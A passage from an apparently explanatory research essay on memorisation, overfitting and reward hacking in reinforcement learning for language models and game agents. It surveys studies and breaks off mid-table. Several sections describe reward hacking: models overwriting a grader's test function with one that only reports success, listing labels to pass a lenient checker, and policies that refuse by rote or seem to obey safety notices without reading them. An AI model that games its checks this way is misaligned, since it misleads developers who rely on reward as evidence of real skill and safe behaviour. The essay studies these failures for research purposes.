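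The policy would have room to store them too. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full reinforcement learning even at rank 1, the lowest possible rank. At that rank, LoRA adds about 3 million parameters to Llama-3.1-8B, nearly ten for every bit the reward could have supplied. A much smaller update would limit memorisation. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes a way to compress what a model has learned from RLVR into a few kilobytes to guarantee a degree of generalisation. A two-kilobyte (16,000-bit) update can hold at most 8,000 answers to questions with four equally likely options.

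### Copying text and storing answers

Reproducing a passage of text takes many more bits than storing a choice between four options. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2025) studied code-completion models in *Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns which outputs people prefer and then scores the policy's attempts. The policy receives only the score, not the completion that the reward model learned to favour.

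Most of the experiments used synthetic Python examples and Gemini Nano-1, a model with 1.8 billion parameters. An example counted as memorised if the model, given the beginning, continued it almost word for word and a control model that had not trained on it did not.

| How the examples entered training | Share memorised |
|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning on the text | 17.6% |
| Training the reward model, followed by reinforcement learning | 0.9% |
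| Prompts for reinforcement learning, after 70 passes | under 0.5% |
| Direct training on preferences, without a reward model | 18.2% to 19.5% |

The last row comes from two Gemma models, so it isn't an exact comparison. Pappu and colleagues describe the reward as a low-information signal for passing on text, which agrees with the bits argument. However, they define memorisation as producing near-copies of training text. A policy could learn to answer C to one question and A to another without reproducing any text, and these results do not show that policies learn such answers slowly from reward.

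When Pappu and colleagues used a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, the policy ended up writing only the character that opens a Python comment, whatever the prompt. They suspect this happened because 40% to 50% of the lines in the examples were comments and the reward model had learned to score all of these examples highly. In a separate experiment, between 43% and 47% of the examples memorised in earlier fine-tuning were still memorised after reinforcement learning, so text that a model can recite after reward training may have been memorised before that training began.

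### Training on a single problem

Memorising one prompt should be very quick. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filled each batch with 128 copies of a single mathematics problem and sampled eight answers to each copy, for 1,024 episodes per step. For both of their main example problems, accuracy on the training problem levelled off near 100% before step 100.

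Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 separate competition problems, and its average across six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same MATH500 score.

One training problem asks for a wind speed and has a stored answer of 12.8, although the correct value is closer to 12.7. In 128 attempts, the untrained model gave 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of cases and 12.8 in 6.3%. At that rate, picking out 12.8 takes about four bits of information, and a single training step would contain about 65 rewarded answers.

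Test accuracy continued to improve after the policy had solved its training problem. With the wind problem, the benchmark average rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a geometry problem, it rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. After about 1,400 steps on the wind problem, the model's answers to that problem began to mix the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages. Its answers to test problems remained readable and mostly correct.

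A policy can fit its training set completely and still learn something general, because different prompts share parameters. We would expect perfect training accuracy both from a policy that has memorised every answer and from one that has learned to solve the problems, so telling them apart requires testing on fresh prompts.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much of the gain came from the reward. Their standard training included an entropy term, which encourages varied outputs whether or not they are right. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the wind problem. Each trained version's score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the benchmark, which tends to inflate it.

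| Training | Fitted the training answer? | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.0 |
| Entropy term only, no reward | No | 63.4 |
| Reward only, stored answer 12.8 | Yes | 71.8 |
| Standard, stored answer 12.8 | Yes | 74.8 |
| Standard, more accurate answer 12.7 | Yes | 73.4 |
| Standard, wrong answer 4 | Yes | 57.0 |
| Standard, wrong answer too unlikely to guess | No | 64.4 |

Encouraging variety without reward raised accuracy by 27 points, so a large part of the total gain did not require information about which answers were right. The policy rewarded for answering 4 learned a false answer and still scored 21 points above the untrained model, but it did worse than the policy trained without reward. This suggests fitting the false answer did some harm.

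The entropy term also helps explain the late improvement. Once all eight answers in a group are right, GRPO gives the policy no reward-based update for that group. Without the entropy term, test performance improved little after about step 150.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model already had much of the reasoning ability, and they attribute much of the gain from some training problems to corrected answer formatting. Elicitation is therefore the most plausible explanation for most of the improvement. Training on the wind problem helped Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct much less, raising its MATH500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%. There are also separate doubts about what benchmark gains in Qwen models measure.

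### Which models memorised

Rahman and colleagues, whose work on corrupted answers came up earlier, also varied the number of training problems from 8 to 2,048. They recorded when each run saturated, meaning the first step at which its average training reward reached 99% of its maximum. With eight mathematics problems, the results were:

| Model | Steps to saturation | Gain on MATH-500 by then |
|---|---|---|
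| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points |

Qwen models generalised from eight examples in mathematics and science. Llama models in every subject and Qwen models on graph puzzles saturated quickly, and their test performance depended much more on the size of the training set. Rahman and colleagues regard Llama's generalisation as meaningful only with at least 512 examples. They describe its rapid rise in reward as memorisation, but it still gained 10.8 points on problems outside the training set, so it cannot have only memorised.

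The number of prompts explains why the memorising models saturated quickly while the climb described above was slow. With a batch of 64, each problem in a set of eight appears eight times per step, whereas each problem in a set of 1,000 would appear about once every 16 steps. A policy that needs to see a problem a certain number of times to store its answer will therefore memorise a small set in fewer steps than a large one.

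The models differed in a similar way in the experiments with corrupted answers. With up to 30% of the answers corrupted, most models performed about as well as with clean ones. In mathematics and science, Qwen kept its gains with up to 70% corrupted, while Llama got worse from 50%. Qwen also got worse from 50% on graph puzzles.

Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, although the researchers had expected that the failing models might produce too little variety. In mathematics, the models differed in reasoning faithfulness, meaning whether the written steps support the final answer, as judged by another language model. Many of Llama's correct answers followed reasoning that did not justify them, as one would expect if the policy had memorised the answers. In science and on graph puzzles, faithfulness alone did not separate the models well, and the best predictor was the variety among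 faithful answers.

Rahman and colleagues then tried to change the outcome by training Llama-3.2-3B on different data before reinforcement learning. Training on worked reasoning slowed saturation and improved generalisation from eight examples, while training on final solutions to the same problems did not. The best results came from training on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the worked reasoning. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between model families, but it does not isolate faithfulness as the cause, because worked reasoning may also teach mathematics directly.

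The time to saturation is not a precise guide either. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated much sooner than its mathematical sibling but gained slightly more on MATH-500.

### When training reward rises without test accuracy

A policy can also memorise training problems and still do well on test problems. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, argue that ordinary RLVR may raise reward on training problems partly through changes that do not help on new ones. They call this implicit reward overfitting.

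Every ten training steps, Ye and colleagues measured how each of the model's weight matrices had changed from the original, kept only the rank-1 component of that change, which is its single strongest pattern, and continued training from there. They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, where the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target, and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. In both cases the training reward ended lower than under ordinary GRPO, but test accuracy differed only slightly. They infer that the discarded changes mostly fitted the training data.

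The experiment does not establish that memorisation caused this pattern, although memorisation would produce it. If a prompt appears only once in training, the policy earns its reward on that prompt before any update based on the prompt, so memorising it cannot explain a high reward. Resetting most of the change every ten steps may also affect the answers sampled in training differently from the test answers.

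The discarded changes also had some value, since removing them once at the end of training lowered a safety benchmark score from 77.4 to 73.2 in a separate experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The main comparison covers only two models, each trained on one dataset. A more direct test of memorisation would compare the same checkpoint's accuracy on its training prompts and on new prompts, with answers sampled in the same way.

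## When memorising the training prompts counts as reward hacking

Memorising the training prompts is reward hacking in the usual, loose sense of the term, but formal definitions are less clear on the matter.

### A definition with two rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares a proxy reward, which training uses, with the true reward, which expresses what the designers want. Let J₁(π) be the average proxy reward of policy π and J₂(π) its average true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

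J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only a clean attic is hackable, because a robot that switches from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning just the attic raises its proxy reward but leaves one fewer room clean. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is not hackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. Any increase in this proxy requires at least one more clean room out of those two, which offsets the loss if the robot stops cleaning the kitchen.

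Now suppose there are 100,000 multiple-choice prompts, 1,000 of which are used for training, and the four possible answers are equally common. Each prompt includes a hint that is right 80% of the time. One policy always follows the hint. Another ignores the hint, answers the training prompts from memory, and guesses on the rest.

| Policy | Training prompts | Fresh prompts | All 100,000 prompts |
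|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Has memorised | 100% | 25% | 25.75% |

The memoriser's average reward is 20 points higher than the hint-follower's on the training prompts, but about 54 points lower over all prompts. If training reward is the proxy and average reward over all prompts is the true reward, switching from following the hint to memorising raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The same comparison works for the puzzle team's unchanging feedback message if we replace the hint-follower with a policy that solves 80% of the puzzles by reasoning.

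The ranking depends on how the developer will use the policy. The memoriser is the better choice if training prompts make up more than about 73% of the prompts it will receive. A developer who only needs answers to the 1,000 training prompts has no reason to object to it.

### One reward, two sets of prompts

A serious objection to calling this reward hacking is that nothing is wrong with the reward. The checker marks every answer correctly, on the training prompts and on all others. The memoriser's 1,000 answers are right, and it deserves the reward for each of them. It fails elsewhere because the developer trained it on a finite sample, a problem already known as overfitting. On this view, calling it reward hacking confuses a faulty reward with a shortage of training examples.

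The wording of the definition supports the objection. Skalse and colleagues compare two reward functions in a single environment, and that environment includes the distribution of starting states. The starting states in this example are the prompts, so the example has one reward function averaged over two distributions of prompts, and the definition applies only loosely.

Memorisation can be forced to fit the definition by keeping all 100,000 prompts as the environment and using a proxy that gives 100 for a right answer to a training prompt and 0 for any other answer. The proxy's average over all prompts then equals the average training reward, which is 1.00 for the memoriser and 0.80 for the hint-follower. The environment now has two reward functions, and the proxy is hackable in the same way as the one that rewards only the attic. However, nobody wrote this proxy. The real checker would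 have rewarded right answers to the other 99,000 prompts if the developer had used them.

The forced version would also make every training set that leaves prompts out hackable, including those that produce excellent policies. Skalse and colleagues show that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. A reward that ignores 99,000 prompts cannot rank all policies correctly. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and point out that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. Hackability is a property of a pair of rewards, so it cannot show whether a particular trained policy has hacked anything.

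*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a definition that does depend on the trained policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking then occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. For a base policy that guesses at random, the artificial proxy above has a weak positive correlation of about 0.09 with the true reward. The guesser scores 25% overall and the memoriser 25.75%, so memorising doesn't count as hacking. If the base policy instead followed the hint half the time and guessed otherwise, it would score 52.5%. Training it into the same memoriser would roughly halve its true reward, which would count as hacking.

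Under this definition, whether memorisation counts as reward hacking depends on what the policy could do before training. That makes sense if the concern is damage, but it is a poor guide to how the policy earns its reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives even less support for calling memorisation reward hacking, because it identifies the problem by verifier reward rising while correctness falls. On the memoriser's training prompts, verifier reward and correctness are equal, so they rise together.

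Researchers also have separate terms for failures under a correct reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification from goal misgeneralisation, which it attributes to training on limited data. In its example, a game-playing agent is rewarded only for collecting a coin, which is always at the end of the level during training. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent ignores it and runs to the end.

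That agent still plays well, but towards the wrong goal, whereas the memoriser only guesses on fresh prompts. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) calls it a capability generalisation failure when a model cannot pursue the intended goal on new inputs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly uses "capability misgeneralization" for incompetent behaviour outside the training distribution. The memoriser fails even on prompts from the same source as its training prompts, so "overfitting" is the most accurate of these labels.

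### The case for the wider term

The objection is right about the checker's individual marks, but a team may also use average training reward to choose between checkpoints, compare methods or decide that a run has succeeded. The average then serves as a proxy for skill on prompts of that kind, and the memoriser gets a perfect score without the skill. The puzzle team looked only at training reward, so it would choose the memoriser over the hint-follower.

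*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes a similar connection through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. Overfitting can be seen as a special case in which the measure is the score on a finite set of samples. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also describes overfitting as an instance of the law. Theorists model reward hacking as a special case too, so the two are related. But two special cases of the same law can be different problems, so this doesn't show that one is a form of the other.

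Some researchers who work on vision-language models do use the wider term. In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell only slightly when they blanked out the images at test time, and they use "reward hacking" to describe a policy that relies on the wording of a question instead of the image. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists "language-biased guessing and bypassing vision" as a main pattern of reward hacking in such models. In both cases, the reward can correctly score the answer even though the policy reached it by an unintended route. The parallel with memorisation is incomplete, though, because the policies that Gao and colleagues tested did well on test questions, so unlike a policy that memorises, they had learned shortcuts that work on new questions.

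Memorisation is therefore best described as overfitting. It becomes reward hacking in the wider sense when a team treats training reward as evidence of the skill the reward was meant to teach. If the team selects its model by accuracy on fresh prompts, it will reject a model that has memorised the training prompts, and "overfitting" is enough to describe the problem.

### A model that overwrites its tests

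There is no such dispute when the reward itself is wrong. Suppose a coding model earns a reward of 1 if its program passes a set of tests. The grading script first defines a function that runs the tests, then loads the model's program, and then calls the function. If the program defines a function with the same name that only reports success, the script calls that one instead, and the model earns the reward without solving the problem. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) lists overwriting tests as a known form of reward hacking, along with deleting the checks inside tests and forcing a program to end early.

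A better grader fixes this by running a protected copy of the tests in a separate process. Overwriting the tests then earns nothing, and further training discourages it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing a verifier before training, which means feeding it many unusual outputs to see whether it accepts any that it shouldn't. The paper notes that verifiers can reward code that doesn't do its job if they run only the visible tests or accept printed output as evidence of correctness.

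None of this would affect the memoriser. Its answer to a training prompt is correct, so a flawless checker would give it the same mark, and fuzzing the checker would reveal no faults to fix.

Fresh prompts have the opposite effect. A model that overwrites the tests can still score highly on any new problem that the same script grades, whereas the memoriser's score falls to 25%.

Helff and colleagues studied a case that looks like memorisation but has a faulty grader. Their tasks describe several trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to state a rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Models trained with RLVR, including the GPT-5 family, often listed each train's label instead, and this passed a checker that tested only whether the labels were correct. Because the prompt contains the labels, a model can use the same trick on a new task.

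Helff and colleagues' stricter checker renames the trains and cars and tests the same output again. A real rule still works, but a list of the old names fails. They then trained two identical models, one with each checker. With the lenient checker, a gap between the two checkers' scores opened midway through training and kept growing, while with the strict checker the gap stayed near zero. This controlled comparison is strong evidence that the checker caused the behaviour, though it comes from a single benchmark.

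| What the policy does | Are its marks correct? | Fresh prompts, same grader | Better grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the tests | No | Reward stays high | Removes the reward |
| Lists labels instead of a rule | No | Reward stays high | Removes the reward |
| Memorises answers | Yes | Reward falls to chance | No effect |

To reduce memorisation, the developer has to change the data or how they choose a model, for example by training on more prompts, repeating each one less often or selecting checkpoints on fresh prompts. Also grading the written working could make memorisation harder, since the policy would need an acceptable derivation for each stored answer. But this would change what the policy is rewarded for, and it might memorise the derivations too.

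### What training reward says about obeying a warning

The same problem affects claims about safety. Suppose a developer trains an agent on 1,000 computer tasks, some of which include the notice "Do not delete any files". The agent earns reward only if it completes the task and obeys any notice. Training reward reaches 99%, and the developer claims that the agent obeys warnings.

If each task always appears with the same notice, or always without one, a policy that has memorised which tasks forbid deletion earns as much reward as one that reads the notice. High reward therefore doesn't show that the policy reads it. The two policies behave differently only when the notice appears on a new task, or on a familiar task that never had it, and by then the agent may be deleting someone's files. Rules and feedback messages in the input raise the same problem. A safety rule worded identically in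 every training prompt is a fixed signal, so training never rewards the policy for acting differently when the rule changes.

A policy can also seem cautious without memorising anything. If 90% of training requests should be refused, a policy that always refuses earns 90% of the available reward, even when the grader is perfectly accurate.

A faulty grader can make this worse. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One of their rewards scored only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusal. As a 2-billion-parameter model earned more of this reward, its responses got worse, according to a much larger model used as a judge. The judge classed 42.6% of the responses as reward hacking. With a reward that also compared responses with reference answers,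 the figure was 25.5%, and average quality improved over the model's starting point.

In a more extreme test, Yao and colleagues gave a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. A policy that always gives this phrase, whatever the image shows, earns the maximum reward. A better reward is the obvious remedy, but a developer could not tell from the reward curve alone whether the model was checking images for danger or had simply learned to refuse.

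Training reward is evidence that a policy follows a notice only if the right action depends on the notice even when the task stays the same. Suppose the trainer picks one of two tools at random each time a task comes up, names it in the notice, and rewards only the use of that tool. A policy that ignores the notice can then earn reward at most half the time on average, however well it has memorised the tasks.

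## Clocks and scoreboards in deterministic games

Years before RLVR, researchers found that a program could win some video games without using the screen. Much of the early evidence comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games for comparing learning methods. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out that the original version was deterministic. Each game always started in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome, so an agent could get a high score by memorising one good sequence of actions.

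They demonstrated this with a program called the Brute, which stores every course of play it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

### How a clock becomes an index

A neural network that receives only the current screen has no record of how many moves it has made. To replay a sequence, it needs something that marks the current step, such as a clock. A clock's reading changes, so it is not a fixed signal, but it doesn't show which level the agent is playing because every level goes through the same readings. However, if a level always starts and unfolds the same way, each reading corresponds to one situation and therefore to one right move.

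Consider a game with five obstacles, one per step. The player has to jump over low obstacles and duck under high ones, and earns a reward of 1 for each obstacle cleared. The order is always low, high, high, low, low. A policy that receives only the clock can learn to jump at step 1, duck at steps 2 and 3, and jump at steps 4 and 5, which earns the full reward of 5. The best constant policy always jumps and earns 3.

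This is quick to learn. If hitting an obstacle ended the game, a learner with perfect memory would lose at most five times, because each collision reveals the right move for that obstacle.

If the game starts two steps late, the first two obstacles pass while the player stands safely aside, and the clock starts at 1 only after they have passed.

| Obstacle | Right move | Clock policy, normal start | Clock policy, two steps late |
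|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | Jump | Clock at 1: jump | – |
| 2 (high) | Duck | Clock at 2: duck | – |
| 3 (high) | Duck | Clock at 3: duck | Clock at 1: jump |
| 4 (low) | Jump | Clock at 4: jump | Clock at 2: duck |
| 5 (low) | Jump | Clock at 5: jump | Clock at 3: duck |

The clock policy gets all three remaining obstacles wrong, while a policy that responds to the obstacles clears them all. But if the clock had kept running during the delay, it would have read 3 when the third obstacle arrived, and the clock policy would have made no mistakes. A late start exposes a memorised sequence only if it puts the clock out of sync with the game.

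### The scoreboard in Sonic

A real game can offer the same shortcut. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which agents earned reward by moving forward through levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The researchers trained the agents on 47 levels until they reached a reward of about 5,000, then tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top-left corner, along with background objects such as clouds, which move backwards as the character advances.

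The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, not the character or obstacles, and it still reached a training reward of about 5,000. It is less clear how one agent managed this on 47 levels. With only a clock, the agent would make the same moves on every level, which may work fairly well in a game that rewards running forward. The score could also help the agent tell levels apart once play on them starts to differ.

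A third comparison measured how much the scoreboard harmed an agent that received the whole screen. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, a gain of only about 10%. The standard deviation between runs was 40. Both networks still scored far below 5,000 on new levels, but the test runs started from several points within each level, so their scores are not directly comparable with the training scores.

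### A model of observational overfitting

To study this kind of failure without the complications of a real game, *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* models what the agent receives as

φ(s) = h(f(s), g(s))

Here s is the true state of the game, such as the positions of its objects. The function f turns the state into features that mean the same thing on every level, and g turns it into features whose meaning changes from level to level, such as a background. Then h combines both sets of features into one observation. An agent overfits if it bases its actions on the features from g. The generalisation gap is the average reward on the training levels minus the average reward over all levels.

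In the simplest version, both functions are linear and preserve all the information in the state. Suppose the right action is Ps, where P is a matrix. On a single training level, a policy can recover Ps from f, from g or from any mixture of the two:

action = α · (Ps from f) + (1 − α) · (Ps from g) = Ps

Every value of α earns the same training reward. On a new level, g changes and the second term gives the wrong result, so only a policy with α = 1 is sure to act correctly. The paper proves that in a one-step version of this problem, gradient descent from a random start cannot remove the part of the policy that depends on g, so there must be a gap between performance in training and on new levels. In experiments on longer problems, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of misleading features.

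The model simplifies Sonic, since real levels also differ in their layout, but it explains why the problem cannot show up in the training reward, even when the agent has all the information it needs to act correctly.

### A frame counter in Pong

*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest test of a clock. It used a deterministic version of Pong that restarted after the first point, with a frame counter drawn as a progress bar above the playing field. Decorative images beside the field depended on the state of the game in one of two ways, chosen at random for each round.

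They trained agents with different parts of the screen hidden. For the late-start test, they made the agent do nothing for a random number of steps while holding the counter still, as in the five-step example. In a separate test, they changed the decorative images. The scores below are regrets, which measure the shortfall from the best achievable performance on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

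| What the agent received | Training | Late start | New decorative images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.001 | 0.655 | 0.699 |
| Everything except the counter | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.642 |
| Playing field only | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Counter only | 0.023 | 0.954 | 0.023 |

The agent given only the counter played almost perfectly in training and failed almost completely after a late start. The agent given the counter and a full view of the ball and paddles also did badly after a late start, while the agent trained without the counter had no trouble. The second result matters more in practice because it means a clock can spoil a policy that has better information available.

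Hüyük and colleagues then retrained only the last part of each network, which turns image features into moves, on the late-start game. This almost eliminated regret for the agent that received everything (0.003), but not for the counter-only agent (0.737). The first agent's features evidently still contained what it needed to play, but it had learned moves that failed when a familiar position appeared with an unfamiliar counter reading.

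In this experiment, a hidden counter is the closest thing to a fixed signal, because that part of the image never changes. Agents trained with the counter hidden could not use it to count steps, and they coped well with late starts. The comparison covers one very short game, and the researchers added the counter themselves.

### Randomised rewards and the capacity to memorise

Zhang and colleagues tested how much an agent can memorise without a clock. They used Cartpole, the pole-balancing task in which an agent normally earns 1 for every step that the pole stays up. They divided the range of pole angles into three equal bins. Each bin had a chance, which they varied from 10% to 100%, of receiving a random multiplier between −1 and 1 for the reward earned there.

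Each starting state had its own fixed set of multipliers. Unlike the random rewards researchers later tried on language models, these rewards still depended on the agent's actions, so the agent could learn them. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the trained agents on the original reward.

The agent learned the altered rewards with one training seed, and so one starting state, but not with 100. The effect with one seed was clearest when the probability was 50% or 100%. With 100 seeds, the agent mostly followed the true reward until every bin had a random multiplier, and then its performance collapsed. Results were similar on a task in which a robot arm throws a ball into a box.

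Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to limited capacity, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because there were at most 300 multipliers and the network had three layers with 512 units in the middle. The agent also had to identify which starting state it had come from, and the positions and speeds of the cart and pole may not reveal this once different runs pass through similar states. The agent may therefore have had enough capacity to store the answers but no way to tell which one applied. Adding a label for each starting state would help to separate these explanations.

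A good score on Cartpole is weak evidence that the agent ignored the random rewards. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a policy that finds any positive reward and prolongs the episode will also do well on the original task.

Network size is an unreliable guide to how much an agent will memorise. The maze experiments in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) linked more parameters to more memorisation. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* found the opposite when agents received only the misleading features g. A network with about 600,000 parameters memorised 30 levels but not 50, one with 622,000 memorised two but not five, and one with 823,000 could not memorise even two. The paper suggests that the extra layers in the larger networks discouraged memorisation.

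### Random starts

The simplest remedy is to vary how a game begins. In Atari experiments, researchers commonly made the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, so that a single memorised sequence no longer fits every game. However, *First return, then explore* (2020) notes that this creates only 30 possible starting states, so memorisation is harder but still possible. Machado and colleagues add that programs like the Brute still perform well, and that the delay has no effect in the game Freeway. The game is still deterministic after the delay, so an agent can learn one sequence for each start, and it can still use any on-screen clock that runs during the delay as an index.

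More varied starts can help considerably. In the ball-throwing task, each seed put the box in a different place. Zhang and colleagues measured average performance over 100 new seeds, where scores closer to zero are better.

| Training seeds | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 |
| 2 | −74.6 |
| 5 | −52.8 |
| 10 | −53.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 |

Five seeds gave most of the benefit, but the number needed depends on the task. When the researchers used five boxes and told the agent which one to hit, it still overfitted with 100 seeds. With only one seed, its test performance improved slightly, then fell as it fitted the training case more closely.

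### Randomly repeated actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy that acts throughout the game. At each step, with a probability of 25%, the game ignores the agent's chosen action and repeats the previous one. Researchers call these "sticky actions". They compared the Brute with the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a well-known learning method based on a neural network, with and without sticky actions:

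| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

When trained and tested with sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders, the two games where it had beaten DQN in the deterministic versions. DQN never lost more than 11%. This shows that DQN can learn without relying on determinism, but not that a DQN agent trained on a deterministic game avoided memorising it.

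In an earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, an agent trained on deterministic games got much worse when the researchers added mild randomness. An agent trained with randomness scored lower on the deterministic games but was more robust. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement-learning experiments, turns sticky actions on by default. In its tests, sticky actions usually lowered scores, but the stronger of two learning methods still scored higher.

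Sticky actions disrupt a memorised sequence when one repeated move puts the player in the wrong place for every later move. They work less well in games that run on a schedule. In the five-obstacle game, the clock policy and a policy that responds to the obstacles would both have about a 56% chance of a perfect run, since a repeated move causes a mistake only at the two points where the right move changes. The obstacles still arrive on time, so the clock policy can still choose the right moves by the clock.

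### Generated levels

Sticky actions also leave the levels unchanged. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, argue that sticky actions address the problem only superficially, because the agent keeps meeting nearly identical states. They propose Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates new levels. Each level is still deterministic, but a memorised sequence of actions does not help an agent that keeps getting new levels.

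Researchers trained agents on a fixed series of levels. Every episode began on the first level, and the agent moved to the next one whenever it succeeded. In most games, the agents became competent on the first several levels. But when the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and in some games it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In many games, training performance improved as the set grew beyond a certain size. We would not expect this from an agent that stored a separate solution for each level, so it suggests that the agents were learning something the levels had in common.

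A policy can still memorise generated levels if there are too few of them. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* reports results for 16 network designs trained on 100 levels of CoinRun, a platform game. Thirteen earned the full reward of 10 in training but scored between 3.0 and 6.5 in testing. Closing the gap between training and test scores can take a very large number of levels. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), agents that could see only a small area around them in random mazes still had a sizeable gap after training on 20,000 levels. However, developers can easily generate new levels to test an agent, much as they can test a language model on fresh prompts.

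### Later changes to the network

Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, try to discourage overfitting by randomly swapping neighbouring positions in the network's feature maps during training. This weakens the link between reward and the exact location of a feature. They report better generalisation on Procgen than with competing methods of this kind. However, the swaps don't change what the features represent, so the policy could still rely on a misleading colour.

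Hüyük and colleagues tested such a colour cue in small mazes. During training, the colour of a locked door always matched its position, so an agent could memorise one route per colour. An agent that received the full image had a regret of 0.002 in training but 0.911 when every door was grey. Shrinking the network's internal representation made the agent less sensitive to irrelevant details but more reliant on colour to choose its route, and its overall performance did not improve. Recolouring all the training doors grey reduced test regret to zero. This made the test easier, because grey was also the test colour, but it also meant the agent could no longer use colour to choose a route.

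## Training vision-language models on blank images

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input. In blind training, researchers train one with RLVR but replace every training image with the same black rectangle, leaving the questions and stored answers unchanged. This is the closest large-scale case of a fixed signal. The checker still grades every answer accurately, because the stored answer belongs to the original problem, but the policy often lacks the information it needs to work out that answer.

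Suppose a geometry question reads, "Lines AB and CD are parallel, and angle 1 is 50°. What is angle 2?" The missing diagram would show whether the answer is 50° or 130°. A policy that knows about parallel lines can narrow the answer down to these two values and will often guess right. The reward could then strengthen its memory of the answer to this one problem, which is memorisation. It could also strengthen behaviours that are not memorisation, such as preferring whichever value is more common in such questions, applying the parallel-lines rule, or stating the answer in a form that the checker accepts.

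### Physics and mathematics with every image masked

In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B on blank images. They used about 8,000 physics problems and 22,000 mathematics problems that GPT-5-mini had judged impossible to solve without the picture. They compared each blind run with a run that differed only in having the real images, and tested both policies with real images.

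Their own test contains 1,000 physics problems, each in four versions. The first version describes everything in words. The second moves the structure of the system, such as the layout of a circuit, into a diagram, and the third also moves the labels and values there. The fourth puts the whole problem, including a handwritten question, into one image. The training and test problems came from the same kinds of textbooks and exams, but no test problem appeared in training. Qwen3-VL-4B answered these percentages correctly:

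| Version of the problem | Before training | Normal training | Blind training |
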